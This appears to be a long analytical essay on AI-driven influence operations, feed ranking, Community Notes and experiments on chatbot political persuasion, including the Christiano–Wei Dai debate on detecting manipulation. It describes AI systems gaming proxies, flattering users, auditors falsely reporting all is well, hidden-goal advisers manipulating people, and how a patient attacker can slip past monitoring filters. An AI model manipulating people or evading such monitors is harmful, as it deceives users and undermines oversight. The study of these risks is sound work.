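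Model refusals help only a little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user's later reports suggest the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help. They describe a wider effort that had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that also used AI models on its own machines.

All of these reports cover detected campaigns, and better-hidden ones may have reached more people. The figures can also overstate a campaign's reach. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of invented posts before the American midterm elections. A high count may impress the operator's employer or persuade real users that a video is worth watching.

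False stories can also reach people through chatbots. In October 2026 a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who would distrust a claim from an unknown X account may believe it when a chatbot gives it as an answer.

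### What engagement ranking selects

Real people write most hostile political posts, and ranking helps decide how many others see them. In April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would repost, reply, or linger for at least two minutes. In simplified form, the score of a post is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*p*₁₀

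where each *p* is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement and each *w* is the weight Twitter gives it. A furious reply and a grateful one both count as replies. The score is a proxy for what users want, and it can go wrong in the same way as an advertising auction that counts clicks.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The users rated all the posts in mixed order. The table gives the difference between the ranked and the recent posts in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary.

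| Users' rating | Ranked posts compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling toward the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking therefore did slightly better than date order at showing people what they said they wanted overall, but it did worse with political posts. The date-ordered posts came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the extra hostility in the ranked feed.

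Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by what the person said they wanted. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favor of less hostile posts, but with only about 20 posts per person, they could not show how such a ranking would work on a whole platform.

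This evidence does not show that engagement ranking makes a country more polarized. Users gave their ratings right after reading each post, and the feelings they reported may fade. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, replacing the usual ranking with date order had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. But those experiments changed the feeds of individual users, so they could not show whether years of engagement ranking had led politicians and journalists to write angrier posts.

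### A filter that works for the reader

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried a more precise change. Their Chrome and Edge extension intercepted a user's X feed before it appeared and sent it to their server, where a language model picked out political posts and checked each for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The server moved posts with at least four of these features far down the feed and sent back the new order. This made the first load about three seconds longer.

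In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed one of two experiments. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent compared with a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics.

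Participants rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the first effect to undoing about three years of growing dislike between the parties. But 2.11 degrees is a small change for removing nearly all the hostile posts, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. This group also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Nobody knows whether the warmer feelings lasted.

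The experiment is more encouraging as a test of defense than its effect size suggests. The filter worked in real time on real feeds, and about three quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience. Visits, likes and reposts did not drop significantly, so a platform might be able to adopt a similar filter without losing much engagement. Stanford (2025) presents the filter as a step toward letting people control their own feeds.

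The extension didn't need X's permission, but it only worked in browsers that let extensions alter pages. Participants had to use X on the web, because an extension can't reorder the feed in a phone app. To make reordering possible in the app, X would have to offer a setting or let outside software rearrange its feed. X could also break the extension by redesigning its website. And without access to all of X's posts, the extension could only reorder what X had already chosen. To add hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds, and a tool for adding thoughtful posts would have the same difficulty. Users also have to trust whoever runs the server with everything they read.

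### Community Notes

Community Notes, X's defense against misleading posts, relies on users. Volunteers write short corrective notes, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note under the post if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter began testing the system in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta introduced its own version in the United States in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking program there.

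A simple vote would let the larger or more active side win. The published algorithm instead tries to explain each rating with

predicted rating = *μ* + *b*ᵤ + *b*ₙ + *v*ᵤ × *v*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating and *b*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The program estimates each rater's viewpoint, *v*ᵤ, from past ratings, without using party affiliation, and each note's slant, *v*ₙ, from who likes it. The product of *v*ᵤ and *v*ₙ accounts for people who like a note because it suits their side. The remaining term, *b*ₙ, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. X has generally required a *b*ₙ of about 0.4 before showing a note.

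The example below has two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, and sets *μ* + *b*ᵤ at 0.3 for everyone. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| First camp | 900 raters, average 1.0 | 500 raters, average 0.8 |
| Second camp | 100 raters, average 0.0 | 500 raters, average 0.8 |
| Plain average | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| *b*ₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Note A wins a plain vote, but only Note B appears. The real program also pulls scores toward zero so that a few ratings can't determine the result. To get a note shown, an attacker would need fake raters with convincing histories in both camps, which is harder than creating a thousand supporters of one side.

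Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut later reposts by about 46 percent, but reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12 percent. Those two averages imply that roughly three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts when Twitter introduced the system, and suspected that notes came too late. Most proposed notes never appear, often because too few people rate them or because raters from different camps disagree.

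In July 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, which people still rate. An AI can draft a note within minutes and check dull posts that people might skip, so there should be more notes, sooner. But each note still has to wait for human raters, and a large number of drafts would leave them less time for each one. An AI trained on those ratings might also learn to write notes that only sound fair to both sides, much as the models in earlier experiments learned to please their users.

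### Why political filters lack agreed labels

Mail filters could learn from users because most people agree about what is spam. Readers can't reliably label fake political posts from the text alone, because a fake post can match a sincere one word for word. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, whose comments claimed that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely say the same.

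Results from Milli and colleagues suggest that a filter trained on readers' labels of hostility would remove attacks on the reader's own side and keep many of the attacks on the other. Community Notes avoids this by requiring agreement between opposing camps, so it can do little on the questions that divide them most.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to judge whether accounts are authentic and independent rather than whether posts are true. This is fairer to unpopular opinions, but it fails when a misleading post comes from a real person. They note that domestic politicians, who post under their own names, are among the most prolific sources of misleading content. Stricter identity checks would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous.

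A false positive does more damage in a ranked feed than in email. Readers can still find a newsletter that was wrongly sent to the spam folder. If a platform quietly demotes a lawful post the week before an election, its author may never find out, and restoring the post after the vote won't recover the audience it lost. This could affect many posts. In the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied, about one post in ten met their definition of hostile, and presumably nearly all of those were legal. A reader who chooses to move such posts down affects only what that reader sees, but if X did it for everyone, it would be deciding how harshly Americans may criticize each other and still be heard.

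## Whether an equally capable AI can spot manipulation, debated since 2019

Most of the filters described so far look for traces of bulk or fraud, such as repeated wording, a forged domain or accounts that post in sync. A patient manipulator with a good language model can avoid leaving any of these traces. The defender then has to judge the message itself and predict how it will affect the reader. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have argued about whether an AI could do this under capability parity, meaning the defender's AI is as capable as the attacker's. They have relied mostly on thought experiments and simple models, because until recently no system was good at either manipulating people or detecting manipulation.

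### Persuading Bob or helping him decide

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) compares persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. A persuader can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search it for ways to win his vote. A helper can't rely on trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning helps with both tasks, but far more when the goal is easy to measure over a short time.

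Christiano expects this difference to spread through institutions. Profit stands in for how well a company serves its customers, and complaints and how safe people say they feel stand in for how well the police protect citizens. As systems get better at pursuing these measures, they find more ways to improve the numbers without serving the purpose behind them. The company manipulates its customers, and the police suppress complaints. Investors who want to do good with their money end up with advisers skilled at making them feel they have done good.

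People can correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. OpenAI corrected one in 2025 when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. But Christiano thinks correction gets harder as systems become more complex, until people have to automate it too and give the automated system a measurable goal of its own, such as fewer reported problems.

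Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how this might go. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme because its training rewarded a rising balance. Developers respond by penalizing gains that later turn out to be fraudulent, and they add automated auditors, then auditors of the auditors. Eventually some auditing programs always report that everything is fine, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a danger they can't demonstrate in terms a person would understand. People start ignoring the warnings because they can't tell the true ones from the false. Christiano wrote that he expected a better outcome than the one in the story, and that he believed the technical problem was easier than he had made it there.

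The history of spam supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Developers have been able to correct spam filters for more than two decades without losing control of them because any user can recognize a bad result in a few seconds. Users could spot GPT-4o's flattery just as easily. Christiano's prediction is about results that look good to the people judging them, so neither case is much of a precedent for it.

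### Why persuasion is easier to train

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described a more practical version of the problem. A developer can train a model to persuade by asking ordinary people whether its arguments convinced them, but training it to explain things correctly requires someone who knows the subject to check the explanations. A rater who knows nothing about pensions can still report that an argument about them was convincing, and that report is equally useful for training whether the model informed or deceived the rater. If a rating takes a minute and an expert check takes an hour, the developer can collect 60 persuasion ratings in the time needed for one expert check.

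Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, replied that the gap is widest in philosophy. People can say whether an argument persuaded them as easily in philosophy as in any other subject, but there is no agreed way to check whether a philosophical conclusion is right. The gap is much smaller for claims that a program can test, such as a sum or an account balance.

User ratings can miss manipulation even when it does harm. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and others, who gave advisers running on GPT-4o a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful. If a fifth of people would have chosen the inferior option anyway, a fivefold rise in the odds would raise that share to more than half. A developer who trained the adviser on those ratings would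 see no sign that anything was wrong. The same weakness appeared in models tuned for sales or votes.

Barnes doubted that persuasive AI would be irresistible. She found no clear examples of easy ways to change people's minds at scale, and argued that evolution should have made people hard to sway on important matters in a short conversation with someone they have no reason to trust. She worried more about AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months. She also thought it matters whether truthful assistants or persuasive systems spread first. People who already rely on a truthful assistant when powerful persuasion arrives can use the assistant as a filter. If the persuasive systems spread first, the people who control them can steer any later effort to make AI truthful.

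### What happens when both sides invest more

Even if attack is easier to train than defense today, that could change as both improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built simple models of what happens when two sides increase their efforts together. One of the models concerns flaws in software. A program has *N* flaws, and the attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses. If one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, an attacker who makes effort *A* against a defender who makes effort *D* can expect

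usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

as long as neither effort exceeds *N*. The attacker finds *A* flaws, and the fraction shows what share of them the defender has missed. Now suppose both sides make the same effort, so that each finds any given flaw with probability *x*. Then *A* and *D* both equal *xN*, and dividing by *N* gives

share of flaws open to attack = *x*(1 − *x*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Share of flaws open to attack |
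|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

If both sides get better tools for finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later, and the danger is greatest at a middling level of search. When both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. Once both have searched a lot, the defender has already repaired nearly every flaw.

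The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which favors the defender. If the discoveries have a correlation of *r*, the share open to attack becomes *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *r*), so a correlation of one half would cut the peak from 25 percent to 12.5 percent. Parity could therefore help a defender, since two sides running the same model may think of many of the same tricks.

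The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. More generally, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that balance will shift toward the attacker and then back toward the defender if four conditions hold:

- The defender wins at any point that it covers fully.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a point with poor coverage.
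- The attack achieves something if it succeeds at one point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time. If every missile that gets through hits the ship, 10 missiles produce one hit on average and 1,000 produce 100. Doubling the number of missiles and interceptors therefore doubles the damage, unless the ship can fire so many interceptors that they form a solid wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

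### Whether anyone can patch a person

Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and similar attacks for future work. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they mention phishing as an example of a new form of attack whose effects are hard to foresee because attackers and defenders discover their tactics partly by trial and error. Their conditions still offer a way to compare different kinds of persuasion.

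Password theft meets the conditions quite well. A company has a limited number of ways to log in, and it can replace each weak one with a passkey. But when the target is a person's judgment, even full coverage may not be enough. In the book-buying experiment, more than half of participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label.

People's vulnerabilities don't stay the same either. Someone who has always ignored advertisements for miracle cures may read them carefully after a diagnosis, and every disaster gives fraudsters a new reason to ask for donations. And while a software company can send one repair to every copy of a program, each employee has to be taught separately to recognize a false invoice.

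A defender might do better by learning types of trick instead of individual messages, because fraudsters reuse the same few, such as false urgency and borrowed authority. However, honest people also convey urgency and cite authority, since some deadlines are real and some callers do work for the hospital. Being open to argument also leaves people vulnerable to manipulation, but this weakness is not worth fixing, because a person whom no argument could move could never learn from anyone.

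Persuasion therefore looks more like the missile case than the software case, except that a person can read only so many messages, while any number of missiles can hit a ship. If someone reads 50 messages a day, a thousandfold increase in the number sent does harm only if more of those 50 are manipulative. Whoever chooses the 50 can limit the attack in a way that a ship's crew cannot.

### What an equal defender can predict

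That choice was central to a debate between Christiano and Wei Dai in the comments on the 2021 story. Wei Dai asked how people could avoid hostile content without retreating into a closed circle of trusted people and AIs. Christiano answered that a manipulator picks a message because it predicts a high value for

P(Paul does *X* | Paul reads the message)

for some reason that Paul himself would not endorse. A defender with an equally good model of Paul can predict the same thing. It can then block the message, or tell Paul what effect the sender intends. If the message makes a false claim, the defender can explain the error. If it makes a threat, the defender can help Paul keep to whatever policy he prefers on threats.

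Christiano considered such filtering the smaller part of the defense. He also expected to ignore messages from strangers, since his attention would be far more valuable in a world full of AI than it is today. People who wanted his attention would usually have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for any harm. As with other sender payments, the defender then doesn't need to catch every attack, or catch it in time. Even if the defender recognizes only one attack in 20, and only long afterwards, the attacks lose money when the deposit is more than 20 times what each attack earns.

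Christiano also saw difficulties. The attacker chooses where to strike, so the defender has to guard every side. Some people would also be less careful than others, and he expected the most easily manipulated to lose their influence over the future for a time, then perhaps regain it through governments that still cared about them. That is a serious harm to accept, since fraudsters already look for those people. He compared the problem to cybersecurity, and thought it was not especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilization to cope with.

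### Honest argument and the danger of freezing opinion

Wei Dai was thinking of a subtler attack. Suppose he tells his AI to talk to Paul in his name, for years if necessary, until Paul adopts a certain religion or moral theory and spreads it to his friends, all without setting off Paul's filters. Every message would look like part of a normal conversation about right and wrong. Paul's filters might correctly predict that the conversation will change his mind, but a sincere friend with a good argument would change it too. If the attacker's argument contains a mistake, it may be a philosophical one that neither Paul nor his AI can find.

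Wei Dai considered a solution in which Paul's filter would learn what Wei Dai would normally say and flag anything unusual, in case an attacker had already manipulated him. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Wei Dai came to a surprising view, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would raise his risk of being blocked, and he might keep it to himself. What people came to believe would then depend on what the filters predicted they would believe. The error could be permanent, because nobody could tell a sincere proposal for a better filter from an attempt to weaken the existing one.

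Strict filtering would also suit dogmatic people best. Wei Dai had pointed out earlier that people who are certain of their values can tell their AI to block anything that might change those values. People with doubts can't do that without losing the conversations they need to resolve them.

Christiano replied that he had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business, not of people trying to answer moral questions together. He suggested that people could postpone the hardest moral questions until after the most dangerous period of technological change, and meanwhile tell their AIs not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. He worried more that people would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. His worry was justified, because elections and wars raise moral questions that people cannot postpone.

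He also gave a more formal argument. Let *J* be the judgment Paul would reach after ideal reflection and *K* the one he actually reaches. Paul's AI observes *K* and uses it to estimate *J*. If the AI has all the information the attacker has, no message can push its estimate in a direction the attacker could predict, because the AI would have predicted the same push and allowed for it. For example, if it predicts that a certain film will make Paul 20 points more favorable to a charity whether or not the charity deserves it, it subtracts 20 points.

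Christiano conceded that nobody has a definition of ideal reflection and that an attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not. The method can also overrule the user, since Paul may want his AI to act on his current opinion of the charity rather than subtract 20 points from it.

A filter could avoid some of these judgments by only describing what a message does. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates identifying manipulation from deciding whether it is morally wrong. A filter that did the same might tell Paul that a message plays on his emotions or on social pressure, and leave the judgment to him. This would help against a fraudster who invents a crisis, but less against Wei Dai's imagined attacker, who relies on arguments.

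### Choosing the best of ten messages

Christiano thought a defender could catch even an attacker whose messages all look natural. Suppose the attacker's AI writes several things that an honest person might say, then sends the one that moves Paul furthest toward *X*. No single message is suspicious, but after a few, the defender should notice that they keep pushing in the same direction.

As an illustration, suppose that the effects of ordinary messages follow a bell curve, and that the attacker sends the most effective of ten each time. On average, each message sent will be about 1.5 standard deviations more effective than an ordinary one. One such message wouldn't stand out, because about one ordinary message in 16 is at least as effective. But four ordinary messages would match the combined effect of four of the attacker's only about once in 1,000 times. A filter that flagged combined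 effects of that size would catch roughly half of these attackers by the fourth message.

An attacker can respond by trying to move Paul less with each message. The table shows how many messages it takes, on average, to reach the same one-in-1,000 level, and how far the attacker has moved Paul by then, if the effects simply add up.

| What the attacker sends | Average extra effect per message | Messages before it stands out | Total extra effect by then |
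|---|---|---|---|
| The best of 100 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| The best of 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| The better of 2 | 0.56 | 30 | 17 |

The patient attacker needs many more messages but moves Paul almost three times as far before the filter detects the manipulation. Real effects would add up less neatly, since people forget and grow tired of a subject. Still, the example suggests that a manipulator benefits more from a long relationship than a short one, as Barnes feared.

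False alarms would also be a problem, as with other rare messages. If one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, about two thirds of this filter's flags would be wrong.

All these figures depend on the defender knowing what ordinary messages would have looked like. If *X* is true and the evidence for it is strong, honest people will send persuasive messages too. If their messages also average 1.5 standard deviations above what the defender expects, the attacker's four messages would be typical. Only the attacker saw the nine messages it rejected each time.

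On a familiar subject, such as whether to buy an extended warranty, a defender with an equally good model could write ten ordinary messages and compare them with the one it received. Christiano thought this comparison would fail only when the right answer depends on something other people know and the user and his AI don't, or when the user wants his AI to defer to a discussion that includes other people. But the first exception is broad, because people talk to each other largely to learn what they don't already know. A voter who hears from strangers that a distant factory is poisoning a river, for example, has no independent sample of what honest residents would say.

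### Defenses that don't judge the message

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on anyone's ability to recognize manipulation in the text. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favor defenses that act after a model has written the message, because the model has no information about what the sender plans to do with it.

A developer could give the model much more information about its users so it could judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs, and would create new ways for private data to leak. They still think training models to refuse harmful requests has some value because it slows down casual offenders. But they warn against making models useless for studying attacks, since defenders would lose the tool while determined attackers trained their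 own. The same probably holds for persuasion, because a model that could not predict how a manipulative message works would be poor at filtering such messages.

Their preferred defenses can avoid the question that divided Christiano and Wei Dai. A passkey or a delay on large transfers works the same way whether or not the email that prompted the login or transfer was sincere. But these defenses need a later step that someone can check or reverse, such as a payment. A vote has no such step because the ballot is secret and final, and a new belief may not lead to any act that a defender could delay.

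Not everyone agrees that defenders generally come out ahead. A few months earlier, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) had argued in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that attack is often easier, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Their example is deepfake disinformation, because the tools are easy to get and the effects are hard to predict or counter. They also say that AI may favor attackers in one area and defenders in another. They rely on general reasoning and examples instead of measurements, and a few large companies can sometimes supply the coordination that defense needs, as they have with email.

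*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI may bring far greater changes. If it does, decades of experience with human fraudsters may be a poor guide to future attackers. That would matter most for defenses that rely on someone seeing through a deception, such as staff training. It would matter less for passkeys, which don't depend on anyone spotting the deception.

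Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that progress in AI makes deception easier to detect, partly because defenders can look inside the system they are checking. This helps a company check its own chatbot, but a person who receives a message usually can't look inside the model that wrote it.

### What parity assumes

Christiano's claim that an equal defender can see what the attacker sees depends on more than the quality of the two models, which may even be the least important factor. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026), an AI adviser with a hidden goal tried to influence people's decisions and succeeded 65.4 percent of the time. When a weaker "warden" model read the conversation and privately advised the user, the success rate fell to 30.4 percent. In simulated conversations, where AI also played the user, wardens much less capable than the manipulator still reduced its success rate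 by 21.2 percentage points on average. This may be because finding the fault in a pitch is easier than writing a good one.

Equal information is harder to arrange than equal capability. The attacker has information about its own goal, the messages it decided not to send and what it is telling other people. The defender may have more information about the reader if it can see his bank account and years of his mail. A large platform can also compare what one sender tells thousands of users. Both defensive advantages require people to give up a good deal of privacy.

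The defender also needs a standard of good reasoning to compare the message with. In the warden experiment it mostly had one, because one job candidate was stronger than the other and one investment fund had better expected returns. Even so, the warden sometimes mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering, and across all tasks it lowered honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. In a dispute over abortion or immigration, the two sides disagree about which decision is better, so a filter can't measure how far a message has led someone away from the better one.

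Finally, the defender has to be loyal to the user. The researchers ensured this in the experiment, but a commercial filter might belong to a company that also sells influence. Christiano argued in a 2019 essay that an automated defense can develop the faults it is meant to catch, because its training also rewards what people can measure. For example, a filter that learns from users' approval may let through manipulation that users find pleasant. The more people rely on the same filter, the more an attacker gains by corrupting it, because that is easier than persuading each person separately.

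## Chatbots that argue politics, since 2024

Christiano and Wei Dai could only guess how far an AI might move someone's opinions in conversation. Researchers have since measured it, mostly on political questions. Volunteers rate their agreement with a statement, such as one about immigration or housing, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each volunteer either to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a control group, which has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

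effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so the conversation should account for any later difference between them. The control group matters because people often answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

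An effect of 10 points measures how far ratings moved, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Suppose three voters rate a proposed tax at 20, 45 and 80, and a chatbot raises each rating by 10. Only the second voter crosses the midpoint, so the number who switch depends on how many started near it. Ratings are also easy to change, while people vote later, after much other news.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

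*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
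|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Picking replies with a model trained to predict changes of opinion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

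The last row is surprising because many people fear AI persuasion for its ability to tailor a message to each voter. Techniques that campaigners value did not help much either. Models that appealed to the listener's moral values, or used the sympathetic questioning known as deep canvassing, did worse than models told only to be persuasive. The models that did best filled the conversation with checkable claims.

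A conversation with a model was also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either conversation or tailoring over one generic message. The two studies therefore agree about tailoring but not about conversation, and the larger one is better able to detect a difference of three points.

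### Rewarding a change of opinion

The second row of the table describes a simple form of training for persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. The attacker in Christiano's debate with Wei Dai picked its messages in almost exactly this way. The method raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of the older GPT-4o. Someone can therefore build a persuasive chatbot from a small free model, without a large company's permission or its safeguards.

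The method optimizes a proxy of the kind Barnes described, because it rewards a false argument as much as a true one if both move the rating equally far. In the open models, it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

Other changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy more. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent, or six to seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

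The falsehoods seem to be a side effect. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate ones.

That holds for ordinary policy questions, where each side has some true evidence to offer. Conspiracy theories have very little true evidence behind them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models changed average belief substantially in both directions, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the conspiracy. Models instructed to give only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies, so some of the persuasive effect came from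 falsehoods.

### Arguing for a candidate

People hold firmer opinions about well-known politicians than about most policies. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 citizens chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved almost four points toward her, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and reached double digits in Massachusetts on whether to legalize psychedelic drugs.

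About a third of the effect remained a month later. Talking about policy worked better than talking about personality. In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though every model had instructions to stick to facts.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a realistic estimate for political advertising, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage, since ratings change more easily than votes. The participants had also volunteered, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Science Media Centre Spain quotes an expert who points out that nobody measured how they voted. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language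 Models*, testing chatbots and standard campaign advertisements in the same experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots were still more persuasive than the advertisements, and among the chatbots, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Skilled people who can reply are a harder comparison for AI than advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations on ten British policy questions. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

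The researchers gave the human side considerable help. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

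| Persuader | Effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 survey workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual debater or survey worker had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, 48 percent supported it after the conversation, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. The debaters' effect was one point higher with coaching, but that difference could be due to chance.

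The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write about as little as the coached debaters and wait about as long before replying. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With both limits in place, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with the debaters.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and the number of claims accounted for nearly all of the AI's advantage. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. Participants' suspicions that the other party was making things up hardly correlated with the share of false claims. A filter for false political claims therefore can't learn from listeners' complaints as a spam filter does. Listeners couldn't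 keep up by checking the claims themselves either, because 37 claims at a minute each would take 37 minutes, and the typical conversation lasted 14.

*Just the Facts* (2026) complicates the explanation. It describes an experiment in which an AI that argued people out of conspiracy beliefs did no worse when it wrote about half as much. But the shorter version still made 17.7 claims per conversation, down from 26.2, a much smaller cut than from 37 to 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as a rough fit to the debating results suggests, the smaller cut should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of what the conspiracy experiment could rule out. So more claims seem to help, but each one adds less than the one before.

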